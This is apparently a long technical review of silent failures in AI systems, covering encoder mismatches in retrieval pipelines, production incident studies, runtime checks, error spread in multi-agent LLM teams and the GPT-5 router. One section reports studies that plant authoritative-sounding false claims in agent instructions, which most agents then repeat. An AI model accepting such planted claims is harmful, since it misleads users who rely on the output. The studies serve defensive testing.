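A system could also keep the old model and use it for the cases where the new one is likely to regress. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of such cases in updates to small open models. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same answer helped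 more often. No sign worked best for every update. Comparing the models means running both and reading their internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. It is also impossible for a customer whose provider has already withdrawn the old model.

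## A search index and a language model that no longer match

Many chatbots that answer questions about a company's own documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component, the retriever, fetches passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. This lets the system use facts that are private or newer than the language model's training data. The system also depends on a smaller trained model, the encoder, which makes the documents searchable. Changing the encoder can ruin the answers without triggering an error message.

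### How retrieval works

An encoder, or embedding model, turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length. Training teaches it to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, built a small system with the usual steps:

1. The encoder, MiniLM, turns every passage into a vector of 384 numbers, and an index stores the vectors.
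2. When a question arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector.
3. The retriever compares this vector with the stored ones and returns the three closest passages.
4. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the question and the passages. Its instructions are to answer only from the passages, or to reply "Not enough information".

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a document vector d,

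similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

where q · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors as arrows. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Documents and questions from different encoders

Suppose a shop has three help pages and a customer asks how to send back a coat. Encoder A gives the question the vector (0.96, 0.28), and encoder B gives it (0.28, 0.96).

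| Page | Vector from A | Vector from B | Similarity, A for both | Similarity, B for both | Similarity, question from A and pages from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Delivery | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Parking | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The two encoders are equally good, and B lists the numbers in the opposite order. Training controls how an encoder's own vectors relate to each other, but it doesn't make separately trained encoders use the same directions for the same meanings. When A encodes the question and B encodes the pages, the parking page ranks first, with the score the returns page should have had.

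When the two encoders produce lists of the same length, every type check passes, and the retriever returns its usual number of passages because it picks the closest ones, however far away they are. If the lists had different lengths, the calculation would fail and somebody would probably notice.

Real encoders can be just as incompatible. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) compared the vectors that different encoders gave the same texts. The average similarity was −0.03 for one pair of encoders and 0.01 for another. For both pairs, the share of texts whose closest match was the right one rounded to zero.

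*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports a milder loss. On three text collections, searching an old index with a new encoder's question vectors kept 59% to 72% of the new encoder's recall, which is the share of the right documents that a search finds. It kept only 21% when the old encoder was much simpler. The 59% to 72% figures are hard to interpret because the old encoder's vectors have 384 numbers and the new one's have 768, so comparing them requires some conversion. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*When the Bill Falls*, 2026) fitted a rotation to line up the two sets of vectors in a similar upgrade, but their search still reached only 46.8% of the new encoder's recall.

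### Nine days of answers from the wrong documents

Paul and Nandy's 2026 workshop paper on 150 incidents includes an encoder mismatch at an unnamed company. A scheduled job re-encoded the documents with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small instead of the older text-embedding-ada-002, but the system kept encoding questions with the older model. Both models produce 1,536 numbers by default. The average similarity of the retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

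The mechanism is sound, but a score of 0.41 is surprisingly high for it. If vectors with 1,536 numbers pointed in random directions, their similarities would have a standard deviation of about 0.026 (1/√1536), and the best match among a million documents would score only about 0.12. This estimate is rough because real vectors are not spread so evenly, but it agrees with a report in *Pinecone Query Embedding threshold for text-embedding-3-large and curbing dimension*. There, gopalika.sharma, a customer of the database company Pinecone, saw scores between 0 and 0.1, which the reply attributed to vectors from incompatible models.

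A drop in similarity score from 0.78 to 0.41 is about what engineers would see after a correct migration, with both the questions and the documents using the newer encoder. The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* compared five words, including "apple" and "Jamaica", and found an average similarity of about 0.85 with ada-002 and 0.43 with its successors. A developer in the forum thread *Cosine distance changing with new embedding models?* noted that unrelated texts barely scored below 0.7 with ada-002 but approached 0 with the newer models.

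Perhaps the company had changed both encoders and the bad answers had another cause. A half-converted index would not easily explain the figure either, because the retriever would favour documents that still had old vectors, and their scores would stay near 0.78. Paul and Nandy don't give enough detail to tell, so the incident is weak evidence for how often this mismatch happens or how much harm it does.

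### Eleven days after an index rebuild

In the paper's other main example, a RAG system ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, had dropped from 0.82 to 0.59. Rebuilding the index had changed how the system normalised its vectors, and 40% of the retrieved documents were now irrelevant. The monitors tracked each component's response times, error rates and uptime, which all looked normal.

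Normalising usually means scaling a vector to length 1. That shouldn't affect cosine similarity, which already divides by the lengths. But many systems, including Fasolino's, save time by storing vectors at length 1 and calculating only q · d. If a rebuild leaves out the scaling, documents with long vectors get inflated scores. In the shop example, if encoder A's parking vector were (0, 5) instead of (0, 1), it would score 0.28 × 5 = 1.4 and beat the returns page's 0.96. The explanation is plausible if the system used this shortcut, although its scores would then no longer be cosine similarities.

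### The 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy took 97 of their 150 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. The other 53 come from a small number of companies, in anonymised reports that outsiders can't check. Every incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer.

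The two researchers separately recorded where each failure began, how it spread, what caused it, and how and when someone detected it. They then grouped the incidents into 23 types of failure. Their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but they calculated it after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it is a poor measure of how well their independent judgements matched.

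Retrieval failures were the largest category, with 38 incidents, 16 of which involved outdated or mismatched vectors. Silent failures made up 51% of the total and went undetected for an average of 4.2 days, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true gap may be wider, because failures that nobody has noticed have no documented cause and so can't be included in the collection.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a smaller study, includes full reports on 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, so readers can check the evidence. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something wrong.

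In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in place of the news a language model was supposed to analyze, and the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened. Wu selected only silent failures, so the study can't show how common they are. He and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers. But the longest-lasting failures occurred between components, where no test ran, which agrees with Paul and Nandy's account.

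### Testing runtime checks

Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components: a query router, a retriever, a reranker that reorders the search results, a language model, a component that calls outside tools, and an orchestrator that coordinates the rest. They designed one artificial fault for each of their 23 failure types, such as secretly swapping the encoder. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each of five protections.

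| Protection | What it does | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after 5 failures in 30 seconds and sends a fallback response | Failures reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 ms, plus 30 seconds of fallback responses after it trips |
| Quality gate | Scores the retrieved documents and checks the answer against them | Caught 73% of silent failures | Typically 120 ms per request |
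| Typed interface | Checks the format of data at each boundary | Prevented 92% of integration failures | 5 to 15 ms per boundary |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense for the request | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks | 80 to 150 ms |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and usage limits | Faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% | 18% more peak memory |

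Systems with at least three protections recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring.

Several of these protections would ordinarily miss an encoder mismatch. A circuit breaker that counts failed requests never trips, because no request fails, so Paul and Nandy recommend that it also monitor output quality. A typed interface accepts any list of 1,536 numbers unless engineers add the encoder's name and version to the format and reject vectors that don't match. Even that check may not be enough. Berhane (2025), in *Mismatch in Similarity Search Results, OpenAI vs. Azure OpenAI Embeddings*, described a search that ran without errors but returned unrelated documents, although both sides used 1,536-number ada-002 vectors, from two different providers. A user's report can't establish the cause, but it shows why engineers should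 also test the search results.

The quality gate is the most promising defence, but its settings depend on the encoder. Paul and Nandy's gate required an average similarity above 0.62. With ada-002, almost any text would pass, since even unrelated texts rarely score much below 0.7. With text-embedding-3-small, the same threshold would probably reject many good results. A team that upgrades its encoder correctly but forgets to adjust the gate would create a new boundary failure. The gate also compares the answer with the retrieved documents, but this check can't detect wrong documents, because an answer can be faithful to an irrelevant page.

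### How far to trust the results

The percentages come from one test system, and the same researchers defined the failure types and designed both the faults and the protections. They acknowledge that unstructured monitoring is a weak baseline, since many teams at least retry failed requests after increasing delays. They also give no false-alarm rates, which matter for a quality gate because one that rejected every answer would catch 100% of silent failures.

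The paper and its slides differ on some points. The paper describes experiments with injected faults, while Paul and Nandy's slides also mention comparisons between "matched incident cohorts". According to the paper, no single protection addresses more than 40% of the failure types, whereas the slides give 40% as the largest reduction in recovery time from any one protection.

One of the incidents is almost certainly wrong as described. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript program, failed an exact equality test, and caused the system to silently drop 23% of its results. But both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 0.0000000000000001 apart. The supposed change is a tenth of that gap, so both programs would store the same number and the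 test would succeed.

A similar failure could happen if one component used single precision, as many trained models do. The nearest single-precision number to 0.85 is about 0.85000002, which differs from the double-precision value. A typed interface that checked only that the value was a number would accept both, so the fix would have to specify the precision or replace the equality test.

### What a language model does with the wrong text

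Stronger studies than Paul and Nandy's show that whether a language model writes a confident answer depends on the documents it receives, the model and the instructions. Paul and Nandy assume that it will write one whatever the documents are.

When Fasolino gave Llama 3.1 8B strict instructions and three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It could answer many of the questions without the passages, and was right 83.7% of the time when the prompt let it draw on its training. Under strict instructions, an encoder mismatch might therefore cause a sudden rise in refusals, which is easier to notice than wrong answers. But the test covered only one small model and 37 different questions.

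Passages that are on topic but lack the answer are a harder test. They are probably also closer to what a mismatched index returns, because a company's documents tend to resemble each other. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 language models on questions about Minecraft. For 300 of the questions, the answer appeared on the game's wiki only after the searchable copy was made. One question asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the retrieved pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Some models answered that they didn't know, some invented a number, and some stated that copper horse armor doesn't exist.

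On average, the models correctly indicated that they lacked the answer in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and 56.4% with one round of it. Letting the models trigger up to two more rounds lowered this rate to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions. Adding query rewriting and a reranker, both meant to improve retrieval, also lowered the rate for all 12 models tested. A retriever that finds more relevant-looking text may therefore make it harder for the language model to detect that the answer is missing.

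Larger models answered more questions correctly, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how often it declined unanswerable questions. Training one small model to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise found that many models filled gaps with plausible but unsupported statements, while some refused questions they could have answered from the documents.

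An earlier paper, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the Minecraft result, because it found that retrieval made models decline questions less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval but only 18.6% with it. The results probably differ because every question in *Sufficient Context* had an answer. The retrieved text often supplied it, so the drop in refusals was partly an improvement. But when the text was insufficient, the models still often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

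Text that contradicts what a model has learned can be more harmful than irrelevant text. Fasolino altered names and numbers in retrieved passages or inserted negations. Among questions the model had answered correctly from clean text, it failed on 35.7% when one of the three passages was altered, 54.0% when two were and 72.0% when all three were. Some of these failures were refusals, and 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail also said the information was insufficient.

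According to the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models tend to rely on memory for well-known facts and on retrieved text when their confidence is low. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the effect of a contradiction between the two depends on the task and on how plausible the text is. Fasolino's questions were about well-known facts, yet the model often failed to answer from memory, probably because the prompt restricted it to the passages. An instruction that prevents invented answers when retrieval finds nothing useful can therefore make a model more vulnerable to false passages.

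Joren and colleagues had a second language model read the question and the passages and judge whether they contained enough information for an answer, a check that doesn't depend on similarity scores. It was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Blocking every answer that failed this check would block too many correct ones, because models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the text was insufficient. The researchers instead combined the judgement with the answering model's own confidence, which raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

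### Replacing an encoder safely

Companies have good reasons to change encoders. For example, OpenAI's *text embedding ada 002* page lists the newer small encoder at a fifth of the older one's price. Zhao and colleagues describe the standard method as encoding every document again, building and checking a second index, and then switching users to it. For hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of computing on specialised processors.

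A small trained converter called an adapter can translate the new encoder's question vectors into the old encoder's form, so the old index can stay in use. Vejendla reports that adapters recovered 95% to 99% of the new encoder's recall. Zhao and colleagues object that an adapter is useful only if it beats the old encoder. In one of their upgrades, recall rose from 0.8335 to 0.8805, so an adapter had to reach 94.7% of the new figure to match the old system, but the best of five adapter types reached only 64%. Adapters beat the old encoder in only one of 15 encoder pairs, by a margin too small to matter.

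In a method that worked better, the old index picked 50 candidates for each question and the new encoder scored them. In the same upgrade, recall came within 0.0023 of the new encoder's when only 26.4% of the documents had new vectors. Users had to wait while the system encoded any candidates that still lacked new vectors, which took up to 187 milliseconds for 50 documents, or longer if other encoding was already under way. The company would still have to encode the remaining documents before it could retire the old index.

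Whichever method engineers choose, they need to test the live system with questions whose correct source passages they already know. If a test program encoded the questions with the new model, the new index would pass even if the live system were still encoding customers' questions with the old one.

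## Teams of language-model agents: errors in handed-over work

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, often with tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Engineers can split a large task among several agents by giving each one a role in its instructions. For example, a planner divides the task, workers carry out the parts, and a checker reviews the results. The agents are often copies of one model, and they usually pass work to each other in ordinary language.

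A program that takes a date as input can reject the word "blue", while a language model reading another agent's report will accept almost any text and usually fills in missing details. This makes agents easy to connect, because nobody has to define an exact format. But a false sentence has the same form as a true one, and its wording doesn't show whether the agent that wrote it looked the fact up or guessed.

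### A wrong number on its way to the checker

Suppose an office asks a team of agents to book a hall for 120 people on 14 May, for at most £700.

1. The planner finds an email about last year's event and tells the worker to look for a hall for 80 people.
2. The worker finds Mill Hall, which seats 90 and costs £600. It reports that the hall is free on 14 May, meets the capacity requirement and is within budget.
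3. The checker has to confirm the date, capacity and price, but it receives only the worker's report. The report covers all three points, so the checker approves the booking.

The worker followed its instructions correctly, so its choice of hall is a propagated error. The checker could not find the mistake because the report contains neither the 80 nor the 90. It would have needed both the office's original request and the size of the hall. A form with a field for the number of seats would have made the worker write "90", but it would also have accepted the planner's "80".

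*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality to such summaries. The same inequality limits speech translation cascades. An agent with the full record can always do at least as well as one with only a summary, because it could write the summary itself and then make the same decision. The argument assumes that the agent uses the full record well, which language models often fail to do when the record is long. It also assumes that the second agent has no other source of information. For example, a checker that looked up Mill Hall's website could do better than one with only the summary.

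### Failures in 1,642 recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, which are full transcripts of agent teams at work. Each team was built with one of seven software frameworks. The researchers defined 14 types of failure, in three groups, from a close reading of 150 traces.

| Group | Share of failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
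| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%); four others, including repeating finished steps and losing the conversation history (32.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.8%) |
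| Checking | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%); missing or incomplete checks (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

These groups mix boundary failures with other failures. An agent working alone can also drift off its task or act against its own reasoning, and these two types account for 20.6 of the second group's 32.3 percentage points. The clearest hand-over failures are not asking for clarification, ignoring input and withholding information, which together make up 9.5% of failures. Wrong and missing checks add another 17.3% if the checker was reviewing another agent's work. By this count, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the failures happened at a hand-over.

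The rest come from bad task design or weak work by single agents, and readers can't always tell which from a transcript. An agent may repeat a step because the model is weak or because nobody told it when to stop. The counts also record where a failure became visible, which may not be where it began. In the hall example, an annotator might record only the wrong check, although the planner made the original mistake.

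The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88), but their agreement was measured on only 15 traces. A language model labelled most of the collection. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models used as judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions. It also found that wrong runs often finish without an error signal, as in the silent production failures that Paul and Nandy describe.

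Some of the 14 failure types depend on how the team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep private information. Lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps don't arise in these teams, because each agent keeps its own record. Other failures arise only when agents have separate owners or private information, so the 2025 list has no equivalent for them.

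### Planting one false statement

Transcripts of ordinary failures rarely show how far a particular mistake spread. To measure this, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a mistake in the first agent's instructions, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They counted the agents that later stated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that explicitly rejected it.

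The tests covered six frameworks with three arrangements of agents. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and the false notice spread one step at a time. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and the notice spread to most of the team as soon as the central agent accepted it. In a mesh, every agent can read the others' messages, and the notice spread within about three messages. In five of the six frameworks, it eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

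In the two star frameworks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. An error that began with the central agent spread through the whole team in every run. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The central agent therefore stopped most of its workers' errors.

Xie and colleagues fitted a model similar to those that epidemiologists use for infections. If k agents already repeat a claim, the chance that another agent accepts it in the next round is

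1 − (1 − β)ᵏ,

where β is the chance of accepting it from one agent. The fitted β was 0.92 for the chain but only 0.37 for the mesh. In a mesh, though, an agent may get the same claim from several others. With four of them repeating it, the chance of acceptance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%.

In this model, a new error starts to grow if β × ρ is greater than δ, the rate at which agents drop the claim. The number ρ measures how strongly the connections feed messages back through the team, and it is 4 in a mesh of five agents. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic. It is a poor guide for strictly one-way chains, where ρ is 0 and the rule predicts no growth even though each agent can still pass the claim to the next.

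The notice also had an unusual advantage because the first agent received it as part of its official instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final output in at most 11.7% of runs in every setting except one, where it did so in 46.7%. When they made the claim sound authoritative or urgent, it reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. An error from a trusted planner is probably more like the official notice than the plain message.

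*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a test in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent had instructions to use the wrong destination. If another agent warned that the booking named the wrong airport, the automatic judge could count the warning as a false claim, so a team that caught the error could score worse than one that ignored it.

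### A filter between the agents

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that sits between the agents and screens each message. It divides the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record passes. A claim that contradicts the record goes back to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. The safeguard has three settings for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts:

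- The fastest setting forwards them with a label saying that they are uncertain.
- The balanced setting looks for evidence only when the claim comes from an influential agent, such as one that summarises the others' work.
- The strict setting looks for evidence on every uncertain claim.

The main measure was the share of runs whose final output neither contained nor relied on the planted claim. This share was 0.32 for teams whose agents reviewed their own messages before sending them, 0.89 with the fastest setting, and 0.94 with the strict one. Paul and Nandy cite the increase from 0.32 to 0.89 as an improvement in "defensive success", without saying that the lower figure comes from teams that used self-review. In a separate test, teams with no protection scored about 0.02.

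The 0.32 is also an average over plain and disguised claims. Self-review blocked 73% to 100% of the plain ones, depending on the framework. The published figures imply that it blocked about 6% of the disguised ones, compared with 86% for the fastest setting of the filter.

A team that produces nothing also avoids repeating the false claim, so the researchers counted usable outputs separately. With the fastest setting, 88% of runs produced a usable output without the planted claim. Two other safeguards kept the claim out of 79% and 76% of outputs, but only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable output without it. When the researchers left the filter's detection on but stopped it from blocking messages, the share of outputs without the claim fell to 3%.

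Each clean and usable result took about 150 seconds at the fastest setting and 218 at the strict one, compared with 92 for self-review. The filter also had a knowledge base that the researchers built for the test. In the hall example, the filter could have corrected the planner only if its record included the office's request for 120 seats.

### One agent compared with several

Tests with planted errors show how a team can fail, but a team may still do better than a single agent on ordinary work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 experiments, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same tools and the same total amount of computation as a single agent, so each team member could use less computation than an agent working alone.

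The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. "Separate workers" don't communicate, and a program simply joins their outputs. Values marked "about" come from the rounded percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Separate workers | Group discussion | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | 34.7 | about 32 |
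| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and neither needs the other's results until the end. Crafting is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the third had real work to do.

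The small differences in the software row are uncertain because each model attempted only 20 tasks in each arrangement. The same applies to a sixth test, on command-line tasks, where a coordinator lowered the average from 34.4 to 27.8.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with separate workers, 7.8 with discussion and 4.4 with a coordinator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the transcripts, and don't count wrong answers. When the researchers compared failure rates on the tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

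Results varied widely around that average, with teams failing more often than a single agent on some tasks and less often on others. In Minecraft, separate workers failed 83.0% of the tasks, 1.9 times the single agent's 43.2%. In financial analysis, the team with a coordinator failed 36.9%, 0.57 times the single agent's 65.1%.

Teams whose agents checked each other's work through a coordinator, discussion or both made 22.7% fewer factual mistakes on average than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked separately made 4.6% more. The coordinator also reduced the rate at which agents left out earlier information to 8.3%, from between 15.8% and 25.2%. But combining a coordinator with direct discussion raised the rate of coordination failures to 12.4%, from 1.8% with a coordinator alone.

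Tran and Kiela's experiments test the hand-over itself more directly, because all the agents worked from the same question and had no tools. The researchers tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that require several facts, and limited the total tokens (pieces of words) that the agents could use for reasoning. The scores are average percentages of correct answers.

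| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Chain | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Several separate answers and a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning in any arrangement. At every budget from 1,000 tokens up, the chain scored 3 to 4 points below the single agent. Debate scored nearly as well as the single agent on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with debate than alone on the harder set of questions.

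In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a chain of agents. In 23 of these cases, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened with the single agent in 9 of the 72 cases where only the chain succeeded.

The chain did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the input with random words, but not when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which are more like the clutter an agent encounters in practice.

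### Why copies make weak checkers

A second agent catches fewer of the first agent's mistakes if it shares the misunderstandings behind them. If a worker is wrong in 10% of cases and an independent checker misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of cases end with an undetected error. If the checker is instead a copy of the worker and shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it approves all of those (5% of cases) and misses a fifth of the rest (1%), so undetected errors triple to 6% of cases.

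Copies of the same model have the same training, so they are likely to find the same wrong statement plausible. Giving one copy a different role, such as "sceptical reviewer", changes its instructions without adding to its knowledge. Self-review does poorly against disguised claims, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that obeys an official-sounding notice may be following instructions rather than judging the claim plausible.

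Tran and Kiela's results offer some indirect evidence that systems built on the same model tend to fail on the same questions. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, when splitting it did little harm, several answers from one model and a judge scored no better on average than a single answer. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison, the single agent got 786 of 1,175 questions wrong and the chain got 838 wrong. Both failed on 714 questions, compared with about 561 expected if their errors had been independent.

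Some of the overlap between the single agent's failures and the chain's must come from questions that are hard for any model. When both failed, they tended to give different wrong answers. A checker comparing the answers could therefore have noticed the disagreement, but it could not have found the right answer by choosing between them.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, the later agents in a chain turned weak evidence into a confident probability without checking it.

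Using models with different training should make shared errors less common, but there is little evidence that this helps. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that used discussion scored 2.0 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. The mixed teams combined strong models with weak ones, and some used models from only one developer. A better test would combine equally strong models from different developers and count how often they make the same mistake.

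A checker with different evidence may be more useful than one with different training. In the hall example, even a copy of the worker could have found the error if it had been given the office's request and the hall's website.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Many of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded came from old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Stronger models should ignore fewer instructions and repeat fewer steps, but the evidence on hand-overs is less encouraging.

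Tran and Kiela ran their hardest questions on several versions of Gemini without a limit on reasoning. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, each stronger version improved both the single agent and the chain, but the chain never gained a consistent advantage. Kim and colleagues found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, though discussion still helped slightly on the office tasks. If this threshold holds, better models reduce errors but also remove many of the reasons for using a team.

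Checking remains difficult for some newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that an agent wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% with Kimi K2 and 94% with GPT-OSS-120B. In successful runs, the rates were 14%, 43% and 50%. The gap is partly expected, since a run that ends with a wrong answer is more likely to contain a wrong approval, but even in successful runs some of these agents approved bad work quite often.

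A model's confidence can also affect the agents it works with. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.3 was often confident when it was wrong, and other agents adopted its false claims. It scored 0.35 on the study's measure of contribution to the spread of errors, against 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was about equally confident but more accurate. The study's ranking of models needs confirmation, because it also rates Qwen2.5-7B, a small and much older model, as highly accurate.

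These four studies date from June 2026 or earlier, so the latest models may behave differently. Engineers can test their own agent teams by comparing them with a single agent that has the same tools and total budget, and by planting a wrong number in the planner's instructions. The wrong number should look like an ordinary mistake, such as "80 people" instead of "120", because the results for plain and authoritative claims differed so much.

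## Routers that choose between language models

A router picks one model for each request, whereas in a team of agents several models work on the same task. In the simplest router designs, the chosen model cannot hand the request back. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Within days, users were posting examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*.

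### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 as a system of several models. A fast model answers most questions, a slower reasoning model works on harder ones, and a router chooses between them. The router considers the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it needs, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router continuously on records of when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and how often answers are correct. The first two signals can miss errors, because a user who doesn't notice that a fluent answer is wrong has no reason to switch models or prefer another answer.

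The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken and was out of service for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the same post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Altman said OpenAI was also changing how the "decision boundary" worked, so that users would get the right model more often. The decision boundary separates requests that go to the fast model from those that go to the reasoning model.

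The outage is a separate problem from a badly placed decision boundary. During the outage the router wasn't choosing between models, and Axios reports that some queries failed to reach the reasoning model. Engineers can detect such an outage because the share of requests reaching each model changes suddenly, and they can end it by restoring the router. A working router with a badly placed boundary sends some hard requests to the fast model every day. The share then stays steady, and nobody knows exactly what it should be. Users can't distinguish the two problems, because in both cases an answer arrives as usual but is worse than it could have been.

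Altman gave no figures, so it is unclear how much of the disappointment came from the outage, misrouting or the models themselves. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that William Falcon, head of the company Lightning AI, thought the core problem was that GPT-5 did not feel like a leap. Many users were also upset about losing older models. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, suggested to Goldman that the router might send parts of one query to different models and join answers that contradict each other. He said he couldn't confirm this, and the system card describes no such step.

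### What became of the router

OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and a small label showed which model had written an answer, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default.

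Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that after the router arrived, the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. For free users who never changed a setting, OpenAI's deliberate rollback had much the same effect as a permanent router outage.

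In 2026, users gained more control over the choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* lists automatic switching as a setting that people can turn on or off. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a slider for how much thought goes into an answer, and a Think button for free users. OpenAI says users can also choose how much GPT-6 thinks. These controls remove some of the router's mistakes, but users can make the same mistake by leaving the slider low for a hard question.

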